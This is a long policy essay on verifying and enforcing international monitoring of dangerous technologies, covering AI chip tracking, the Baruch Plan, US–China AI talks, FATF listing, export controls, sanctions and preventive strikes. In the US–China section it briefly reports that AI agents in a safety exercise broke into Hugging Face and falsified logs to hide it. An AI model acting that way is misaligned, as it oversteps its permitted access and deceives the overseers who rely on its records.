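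Fake servers can deceive data center inspectors, just as dummy fuel elements can deceive nuclear inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group set up non-working replicas of the missing servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, and one man posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines run. Inspectors can also identify a working chip by a secret cryptographic key built into it, which is much harder to copy than a label.

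The same key makes it possible to check a chip's location from a distance. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most

*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2

kilometers away. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within about 1,000 kilometers. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. An operator can add delay to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but making it seem nearer is harder. It would require a faster connection than the inspectors had allowed for, or control of one of the trusted servers.

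Researchers have built a simple version of this location check for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia says it is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that running a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method can't locate chips while they are in a warehouse or on a ship. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check for exported chips.

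Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is being used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, in a way that does not require rival states to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still need a way to decide from these records whether the work was permitted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests examining a model's training data, but says some of the methods need more research before anyone could rely on them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which favors an international halt to the most advanced AI work, lists the monitoring of known chips among its open research questions.

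| Method | Status in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centers | In use for export controls | Takes many inspectors; fake servers |
| Inspecting by video | In use for nuclear material | AI can generate a false video feed |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Working prototype | No information before chips are installed |
| Recalling random chips to an embassy within 48 hours | Proposal | Needs a register of every chip's owner |
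| Auditing what cloud companies rent to customers | Proposal | Needs access to company records |
| Checking what chips compute | Research | Reaches only the chips that inspectors know about |

Inspections are also easier to arrange under export controls than under a treaty between rivals. The United States can make inspections a condition of selling a chip, which the buyer can accept or refuse. A treaty would require American companies to admit foreign inspectors too. *How to Catch a GPU* sets aside such legal, commercial and sovereignty problems to concentrate on the technology.

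A secret data center would be the equivalent of an undeclared nuclear site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects violators to have small ones at most, because large ones would be hard to hide. An H100 chip running at a realistic 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risks once its training reaches 10²⁵ calculations. A training run of that size would take about a month on 10,000 H100s. A hidden site with 1,000 would need nearly ten months and would draw about 1.4 megawatts of power, no more than many ordinary factories.

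The largest known training runs of 2025 were about 50 times that size by outside estimates, and the hidden site would need almost 40 years to match one. Inspectors who tracked all the large data centers would therefore have a good chance of preventing anyone from secretly training a frontier model. That protection would weaken as training methods improved. Eight kilograms of plutonium will make the same bomb ten years from now as today, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If they cut the amount to a third each year, after four years the hidden site could do the 40-year job in about six months.

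## What a global monitoring regime would require of sovereign states

A global monitoring regime would watch for dangerous activity in every country, including activity by governments, and could have it stopped. No government has accepted one. Existing treaties and institutions contain parts of such a regime, usually with limits that the most powerful countries insisted on.

### Seven demands

To deal with non-participating states, havens and state programs, such a regime would need seven commitments.

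Every state would have to belong to the regime, and none could leave. The United Nations comes closest, with 193 members, all of which the Security Council can bind, as it did in Resolution 1540. But that resolution leaves each government to police its own territory. Nuclear inspections are more intrusive, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea left it. Taiwan is not a UN member because China claims it, yet it has 23 million people, advanced laboratories, and factories that make most of the world's best chips. A regime would have to monitor disputed territory like this without waiting for the dispute to be settled.

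Inspectors would need access to military and intelligence sites. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the agreement expired in February 2026. The treaty covered only two countries and the bases they had listed, and gave neither side the right to enter a biodefense laboratory or an intelligence agency's offices.

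Governments would have to share what their domestic surveillance finds. In 2017 the Security Council required every state to build a system for collecting airline passenger records to help catch terrorists, but only encouraged them to share the records. Interpol, which links the police of 196 countries, circulates requests for arrests, but each country decides what to submit and how to respond. Some governments have used Interpol to pursue dissidents who fled abroad, and they would probably try to use a larger system the same way.

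States would also have to accept limits on their own research. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold live smallpox virus. They submit their research plans to a WHO committee and admit WHO inspectors. Both governments agreed to this arrangement, which covers only one virus. A general regime would have to review secret defense work on any dangerous organism, including those that scientists can build without a sample. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered by mail.

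A global monitoring regime could not give an accused state a veto. In 2021 the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, and Syria could not block the decision. But binding sanctions would have needed approval from the Security Council, where Russia had protected Syria for years. A powerful country can also disable an institution without a veto. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has heard no cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

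A global monitoring regime would need someone to enforce its decisions against any member. The UN Charter of 1945 provides for states to place armed forces at the Security Council's disposal under special agreements, but no state has ever signed one. The Council therefore relies on states that volunteer forces, as it did when it authorized a coalition to expel Iraq from Kuwait. It has never authorized force against one of its permanent members, each of which could veto the decision.

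Finally, a regime that monitored everyone would need to answer to a court whose rulings it had to obey and that it could not abolish. Under the Security Council's al-Qaeda sanctions, states once froze people's assets without giving them a hearing or showing them the evidence. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the European measure that applied the sanctions list to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The Council then created an ombudsperson, whose recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the Council. The ombudsperson protects a few hundred people and companies, and the Council could abolish the office.

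### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed several of these commitments together, though only for atomic energy. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and many of its scientists expected others to build them within a few years. In January the UN General Assembly created a commission to find a way to eliminate the weapons. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that prepared the American position. David Lilienthal, head of a large public electricity producer, chaired its five consultants. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, one of the five, supplied many of the ideas in the report they published that March.

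The Acheson–Lilienthal report concluded that a ban on atomic bombs would fail if countries developed atomic energy themselves and the ban relied on promises and inspections. Peaceful and military work were "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course, so a country could lawfully build the plants it needed for a bomb and then break its promise. Inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. The system would need a great many inspectors with as much expertise as the people they were watching, and the report's consultants doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen. Rival national plants would also keep every government suspicious of the others.

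The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, own the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do the research on explosives. Countries could run small research reactors under license. A country with its own enrichment plant would be violating the agreement whatever it said the plant was for, so inspectors would not have to prove its intentions. Because the authority's scientists would be doing advanced work, they could recognize new routes to a bomb. The authority's plants would be spread among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know immediately and would have plants of their own.

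President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal. Baruch added two conditions before presenting it on 14 June 1946. Violators would face certain punishment, and no permanent member could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working. Acheson thought the language about punishment was a mistake. If a great power broke the agreement, other countries could stop it only by going to war, and the voting rules would have little effect on whether they did.

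Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and would work out controls separately. He rejected any change to the veto, which mattered greatly to Moscow because the United States and its friends had a majority in the commission. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to let foreigners survey its uranium deposits and to abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up their monopoly in exchange for a promise that they could not check inside a closed country.

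At the end of December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Talks were deadlocked by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Some historians blame Baruch, whose demands about the veto and punishment gave Gromyko an easy reason to refuse. Others think Stalin would have refused anyway, since he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. The second explanation seems stronger, because Soviet delegates also objected to international ownership, the central idea of the original report, and in 1947 they offered only periodic inspections of national plants. Many of the scientists who built the bomb favored international control, but Bostrom notes that they had little influence over policy by then.

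International ownership guards against cheating better than inspection does, but it suits only technologies that depend on something scarce. An international authority could own every uranium enrichment plant, but to control a pathogen that five people could make, it would have to own a large share of the world's biology laboratories.

### An alarm at a permanent member's laboratory

Suppose the regime exists and its software flags a military laboratory in country P, a permanent member of the Security Council. The laboratory has bought far more bacterial growth medium than usual, its staff have received an unlisted vaccine, and the sensors in one wing have stopped sending data. P's defense ministry says it is testing a vaccine and repairing the sensors.

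If an alarm at a state's biodefense laboratory goes only to the state's own officers, the ministry can tell them to ignore it. The alarm therefore has to reach someone outside the state at the same moment. The state would object that recordings from the laboratory would show its rivals where it was vulnerable. One compromise would be to send out only the alert and a short description, and keep the recordings sealed until an international panel asked for them. The state's president might also want the alarm, because the laboratory could be acting without permission.

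Under present law, nobody could enter P without its consent. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but in this case nobody has used one. The regime would need a permanent right of entry and inspectors already stationed in P, because the facility's staff could sterilize their equipment within hours.

The inspectors arrive and the guards turn them away. How much this refusal reveals depends on what innocent governments usually do. Say the alarm by itself makes a weapons program 10 percent likely, and a guilty government would refuse entry 95 percent of the time. If innocent governments refuse 60 percent of the time to protect their secrets, the probability after a refusal is

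(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percent. If inspections were so routine that innocent governments refused only 5 percent of the time, it would be 68 percent.

The Security Council cannot judge the evidence, because P would veto an unfavorable decision. A panel of scientists appointed before the crisis could judge it by majority vote. P would probably call them biased, and they might disagree among themselves about whether the growth medium was for a vaccine. Other governments might also ignore a finding they disliked, as the United States did before it invaded Iraq in 2003.

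P has nuclear weapons, so an attack on the laboratory could start a nuclear war. Suppose a real program would have a 5 percent chance of causing a pandemic that killed a billion people, and an attack would have a 50 percent chance of ending the program. If the program is real, attacking saves 25 million lives on average. But if the attack also has a 10 percent chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, it kills 10 million people on average whether or not the program is real. On these numbers, an attack is worthwhile only if the program is more than 40 percent likely to be real, which rules out an attack at the 15 percent from the first case. At 68 percent an attack would be worthwhile, but governments whose cities P could destroy might still refuse to act, and P would know that.

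These numbers are invented, and other countries could try many things before an attack. But even the best evidence might not lead to action against P. A country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies would have much more to fear from the same alarm.

### Multilateral institutions or one dominant power

In Bostrom's argument, strong global governance could come from powerful multilateral institutions built by states, or from one superpower so dominant that it could impose a solution in an emergency. Either would need to control only the gravest dangers, such as arms races in weapons of mass destruction and wars between great powers, and would not have to manage trade, taxes or schools.

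The multilateral route depends on the agreement of countries like P. Bostrom warns that a few holdouts can delay an agreement for decades, and that by the time one of them is ready to join, an earlier supporter may have changed its mind. His main example is the Cold War, in which the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament although both knew that a nuclear war could destroy them. He estimates that eliminating all or most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars.

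A dominant power could act without waiting for a vote. It could force its way into P's laboratory if it were protected against P's nuclear weapons. But nobody could do the same to the dominant power, so at least one state program would remain beyond control. Becoming dominant is also dangerous, because rivals who saw it coming would have a reason to attack while they still could. During the four years when the United States was the only nuclear power, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested using the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, but the American government did not try it.

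Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep its own nuclear weapons in case a country secretly rebuilt an arsenal. The institution would then be a dominant power, and its members would have to agree on who could order it to use the weapons.

### A standby system and shared keys

The standby system that Bostrom suggests would avoid some of these difficulties, because its most intrusive powers would stay off until a specific danger appeared. But someone would have to decide when to turn them on, and the countries hiding the most would have the strongest reason to object.

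Bostrom's "structured transparency" divides the decision to open recordings among several independent parties. Suppose seven institutions in different countries each hold a digital key, and opening a set of recordings requires some number of these keys. Suppose also that each institution independently errs 20 percent of the time, either refusing a justified request or approving an abusive one.

| Keys required | Justified requests approved | Abusive requests approved |
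|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 21% | about 0.001% |
| 5 of 7 | 85% | 0.5% |
| 4 of 7 | 97% | 3.3% |

If all seven keyholders must approve a request, each has a veto, and most justified requests fail. Requiring five approvals is a much better balance, but only if the holders decide independently. Allied governments that controlled three keys could block every request, and if they controlled five, they could open whatever they liked.

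Cryptography can prevent any one person from reading the recordings alone, but governments could still make a separate copy before the data enters the system, or disconnect their sensors, as P may have done. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works and somewhat resists misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

### Tyranny, a single point of failure and capture

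In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argued that a world government would concentrate the dangers that national governments already pose. The Nazi government fell because countries it did not control defeated it. If a world government became tyrannical, there might be nobody outside it to fight it, and dissidents would have nowhere to flee.

Bostrom shares part of this worry and warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". He also thinks people might see such a distant institution as less legitimate, and that it could become slow or drift from the public interest.

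He replies that strong global governance would have other benefits, including fewer wars and lower military spending. He also argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by replacing a worse one that frightened governments would otherwise build in a crisis. This second reply depends on the project remaining careful. If a disaster happened anyway, frightened governments would already have the surveillance equipment in place.

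A monitoring authority confined to weapons of mass destruction would be less dangerous than a broader one. The IAEA, which has a similarly limited task, has inspected nuclear plants for decades without threatening anyone's freedom, partly because it can't compel anyone. But an authority strong enough to overrule a sovereign state could also exceed its mandate, and one that watched individuals would hold far more information about critics and opposition parties than the IAEA ever has.

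A global monitoring authority is probably more likely to be captured by narrow interests than to become tyrannical. Large biotechnology companies might welcome licensing rules that smaller rivals could not afford to meet, and governments might use inspections to learn trade secrets. Lobbyists would find a single world authority especially attractive because a favorable rule would apply everywhere. More journalists and competitors would also look for abuses, but they could do little if the authority classified its decisions.

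In the earlier model, full coverage lowered the 50-year risk from 99 percent to 5 percent. If the authority had a 0.5 percent chance each year of turning into a lasting tyranny, it would have a 22 percent chance of doing so within 50 years. On these numbers, people who think such a tyranny would be as bad as the pandemic should still prefer the authority. They should reject it if successful attempts would happen only once every 1,000 years without monitoring, because the 50-year risk without the authority would then be only about 5 percent.

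### Proposals for an agreement on advanced AI

AI is a better candidate for something like the Baruch Plan than biology is, because the most capable models require large numbers of scarce chips. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes a systemic risk, and would require monitoring of those above 10²².

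Members would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. At the realistic speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so the rule would leave a wide safety margin. It would also affect many universities and small companies. Governments would have to restrict some AI research, including their own. Members could take "protective actions", including sabotage or military attack, against a country that pursued superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. The draft therefore comes close to requiring most of the seven commitments, at least for AI.

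*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year ban on developing superintelligence, with national licensing and an international body to oversee it. It also proposes a joint international laboratory for advanced AI research, which would revive part of the plan for an Atomic Development Authority. The laboratory would give members a share of the benefits, but they would have to agree on who ran it and whether it could release its discoveries.

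Other proposals would require less of states. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent scientists and public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviors of AI that should never be allowed. The call left the exact limits and their enforcement to negotiators. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on deterrence rather than a treaty to restrain the leading powers. They expect governments to threaten to sabotage any rival project that seeks dominance through AI. This requires no consent from the accused state, but a government could mistake an ordinary data center for a bid for dominance and attack it.

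Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence vastly more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same month, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted therefore has little chance while his government holds that view.

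### The US–China dialogue

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, established a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House described the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits and promised another exchange by November, in a fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry welcomed the talks but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

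Even a notification channel needs considerable preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and probably assign technical staff. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites or other computer systems in either country would be one likely trigger. That summer, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it.

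Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so each government has reason to suspect that the other wants safety rules mainly to slow it down. McGuire still expected talks to help both governments understand the risks.

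In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods might help each country recognize a dangerous model, but they would not give either country access to the other's models.

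Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing.

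The new understanding also leaves its main terms undefined. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have yet to decide which military actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard in any case, because an outside observer who saw a missile launch could not tell whether an officer had weighed the decision or simply approved a computer's recommendation.

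*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reported that Trump said he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails". He told a reporter that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he also said he would oppose rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead, and the US government continued to restrict China's access to the best chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times) reported that the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

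So far the dialogue meets none of the seven demands. It covers two countries, gives neither any right of entry, and relies on each to report its own incidents. In the example of country P, the defense ministry would decide whether to report one. The channel could still be useful when both governments want to prevent an accident from leading to war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents. They signed their first limits on nuclear arsenals in 1972, but did not agree to on-site inspections of their missile bases until 1987.

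## How unwilling states could be induced or forced to comply

The Soviet Union admitted American inspectors to its missile bases because it wanted the treaty that required them. A government that doesn't want such a treaty needs another reason to admit inspectors. Other countries can offer it money or technology, discourage foreign banks from dealing with it, refuse to sell it equipment, cut off its trade, stop its ships or attack it. As the measures become harsher, fewer countries will help to apply them and the target has more reason to resist.

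### Aid and shared benefits

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had thousands of its nuclear warheads on their territory. The United States paid to dismantle missiles and secure nuclear material through the Nunn-Lugar program, and all three countries had sent the warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. Ukraine also received fuel for its power reactors and written assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders.

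Aid works best with a government that is short of money or undecided. It is less likely to persuade leaders who think a weapon keeps them in power, especially if they doubt that the other side will keep its promises. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Libya gave up its weapons programs in 2003 in return for an end to its isolation, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

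A monitoring regime could reserve some benefits for members, as the NPT offers its members help with peaceful nuclear technology. But some of the most attractive benefits would be hard to withhold. If members denied vaccines to a country outside the regime, for example, an epidemic could grow there and spread to them.

### Public listing by the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programs. The G7, a group of large rich economies, created it in 1989. The FATF has only 40 members and its standards are not legally binding, but about 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

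Assessors from other countries examine each country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious failings gets time to correct them, and the FATF puts it on a public list if it makes too little progress. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to a plan to fix their problems by set dates. The "black list" covers countries with the most serious failings. The FATF asks its members to have their banks examine business with these countries more closely and, in the worst cases, to take further countermeasures.

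FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June, including Kenya, Kuwait, Vietnam and Monaco. The FATF removed four of them on 30 October, including Monaco, and added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The black list still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

Grey-listing carries no official penalty, but it leads banks to put pressure on listed countries, according to Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book about the lists. Regulators fine banks that fail to check risky customers, but it is hard to know which customers are risky, so banks use the list as a guide. Payments to and from a listed country then become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. Local banks lose money and, unusually for banks, press their own government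 for stricter laws.

Morse found that almost all countries listed by the FATF had a strong law against terrorist financing within five years of being listed, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. None of the listed countries had such a law in 2009, the year before the FATF began its current lists. About 80 percent of the countries it never listed also lacked one then, and they changed much more slowly, though some of the listed countries would probably have caught up anyway. Her earlier paper, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that international banks had moved resources away from listed countries. The countries that depended most on cross-border banking changed their laws fastest, as one would expect if the banks were the cause.

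### Whether new laws change conduct

The FATF's own assessments suggest that much of the change has been in law rather than in practice. According to FATF (2022), 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent of the 120 countries assessed were at most moderately effective at getting banks and other businesses to prevent the crimes. About half had adequate rules for revealing who really owns a company, and only 9 percent applied them well. The FATF criticized many governments for taking a "tick box" approach. Poor countries do worst, and in October 2026 the FATF's president said that 84 percent of the results assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness, according to ANI's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

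The evidence is mixed on whether terrorism falls. Morse reports fewer and less deadly attacks in countries that adopt comprehensive laws, but cautions that these countries may have been taking other measures at the same time. Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) describes preliminary doctoral research on listing rather than laws. In seven of eight statistical models, terrorism was still increasing three years after a country was listed. The FATF tends to list countries that already have serious problems, so this does not mean that listing causes attacks.

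Individual cases show that pressure can sometimes change what a government does. While Pakistan was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list, from 2018 to 2022, its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. Saeed founded the group that attacked Mumbai in 2008, and Pakistan had tolerated him for years.

A surveillance scheme that produced laws without effective monitoring would provide much less protection. In the earlier model, assuming nobody relocated, monitoring that covered 95 percent of attempts and stopped 99 percent of those it covered left a 26 percent risk over 50 years. If it stopped only half of the covered attempts, the risk would be 93 percent.

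Banks that cut off a country also hurt people who had no part in their government's choices. Morse describes how international banks left several Caribbean countries with a single foreign bank each, and how Vanuatu and Nauru for a time had none. The FATF has told banks not to cut off whole countries, but it cannot control what they do.

### Export controls and AI chips

Countries can also withhold equipment. During the Cold War, 17 Western-aligned states coordinated their exports through a committee called COCOM, and any of them could block a sale to the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has many more members, including Russia but not China, and no such veto. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that members agree on lists of sensitive goods but each decides for itself what to sell.

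Controls work best when only a few companies can make a product, as with advanced AI chips. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the best ones to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers of that equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with slightly weaker chips that the rules allowed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 of these chips to train the model it released in December 2024, more than a year after the United States had banned them too.

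Chinese buyers have also obtained banned chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the 140,000 were all H100s working together at the realistic speed assumed earlier, they could perform 10²⁵ calculations in about two days, but they were probably scattered among many owners. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could also in many cases legally rent advanced chips in data centers abroad instead of smuggling them.

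The telecommunications company Huawei is leading China's effort to develop substitutes. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits and had trouble getting enough fast memory. Huawei had eased the chip shortage by getting more than two million chip components from Taiwan through an intermediary, according to researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

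The controls therefore appear to have raised China's costs and limited its supply without stopping its AI development. They have also encouraged the Chinese government to support local producers. In September 2025 its regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A country that no longer needs foreign chips has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for them.

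American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Selling such exceptions will make it harder for the United States to persuade its allies to give up their own sales for the sake of security.

### Sanctions

Sanctions restrict ordinary trade and finance as well as dangerous goods. In a study published in 2007, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged sanctions at least partly successful in about a third of 204 cases. The political scientist Robert Pape had reviewed an earlier version of the data and accepted only five of the 40 reported successes, because force or the threat of force might explain many of the others.

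Counting only the cases in which sanctions were imposed may make them look weaker than they are. Countries that give in to the threat of sanctions never face them, so the countries that do face them are mostly the hardest to influence. In a 2014 article, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of American sanctions has stopped countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programs. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection, both abandoned weapons work under American pressure.

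North Korea was much less dependent. The Security Council has imposed sanctions on it since its first nuclear test in 2006, but the country has kept building bombs. China has been its main trading partner throughout. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on sanctions violations.

Sanctions can also be hard to lift in practice. Companies left Russia after its invasion of Ukraine even where the law let them stay, and Morse notes that many firms had stayed away from Iran after governments eased sanctions there. If a government expects to remain cut off whatever it does, it has little reason to comply.

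### Stopping ships

Interdiction means stopping and searching a shipment on its way to the buyer. At sea, a country usually needs permission from the state where the ship is registered. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship with no flag, and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles hidden under bags of cement. The United States let the ship continue because the buyer, Yemen, was breaking no law.

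The following year President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members promise to use their existing powers against such shipments. More than 100 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. The United States has also signed agreements with states where many ships are registered. Its agreement with Liberia lets Americans board a suspect ship if Liberia does not answer a request within two hours. Even with permission, a navy has to know which ship to stop, as Britain and the United States did when they caught the Khan network's centrifuge parts. Stopping ships also does not prevent people from emailing designs or carrying a small sample in a pocket.

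A blockade closes a country's ports and is an act of war. The United States has imposed one on Iran. On 1 December 2026 President Trump said it would last "as long as we need", according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. The speaker of Iran's parliament replied that if Iran could not export oil from the Persian Gulf, nobody else would.

### Force against groups on another state's territory

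The UN Charter forbids attacks on other countries except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, self-defense can include attacking an armed group in a country that has not consented, if the group has attacked or is about to attack and the government there is unwilling or unable to stop it. Any force must be necessary and proportionate.

The United States used this argument in September 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria. Britain, Canada, Australia and Turkey have made similar arguments. Syria's government at the time rejected the doctrine, and Mexico and Brazil have objected that it has no basis in the Charter and makes force too easy to justify. Russia claimed a similar right against Chechen fighters in Georgia in 2002 but objected to the American strikes in Syria. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that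 Uganda could not invoke self-defense to justify its operations in Congo, because Congo was not responsible for the rebel attacks on Uganda. The court did not decide whether large attacks by an independent group could justify a response.

Even the doctrine's supporters would find it hard to apply to a country that merely refused mass surveillance, because it requires a real group and an attack that has happened or is imminent, whereas Bostrom's five plotters need about a year. If the local police are competent and willing, the right response is to call them. The United States might still act alone if it feared a leak. In 2011 it did not tell Pakistan before raiding Osama bin Laden's house, because American officials thought someone might warn him.

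The intelligence may also be wrong. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, an important source of the country's medicine. The United States said the factory was linked to bin Laden and to the nerve agent VX, based partly on a chemical found in a soil sample. Later investigations did not establish that the factory had made weapons.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

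The "unwilling or unable" doctrine concerns non-state groups, and force against a state's own weapons program is harder to justify unless that state is about to attack. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq never built a nuclear weapon, and people still disagree about whether the strike was the reason.

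*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, defends the strike. It argues that the strike and Israel's 2007 destruction of a Syrian reactor delayed both targeted countries for much longer than rebuilding alone would have taken, because of later events.

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the strike on Osiraq delayed an Iraqi bomb. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, that outsiders would probably have noticed an attempt to misuse it, and that the attack may have made Saddam Hussein more determined. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons program but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

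The disagreement depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. If Saddam would eventually have used it for a bomb, the strike removed the easier route. If he might have been content with a civilian program that inspectors could visit, the strike replaced a possible danger with a hidden one. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence favors the second view, though nobody can be sure what Saddam would have decided later, especially since he was already at war with Iran.

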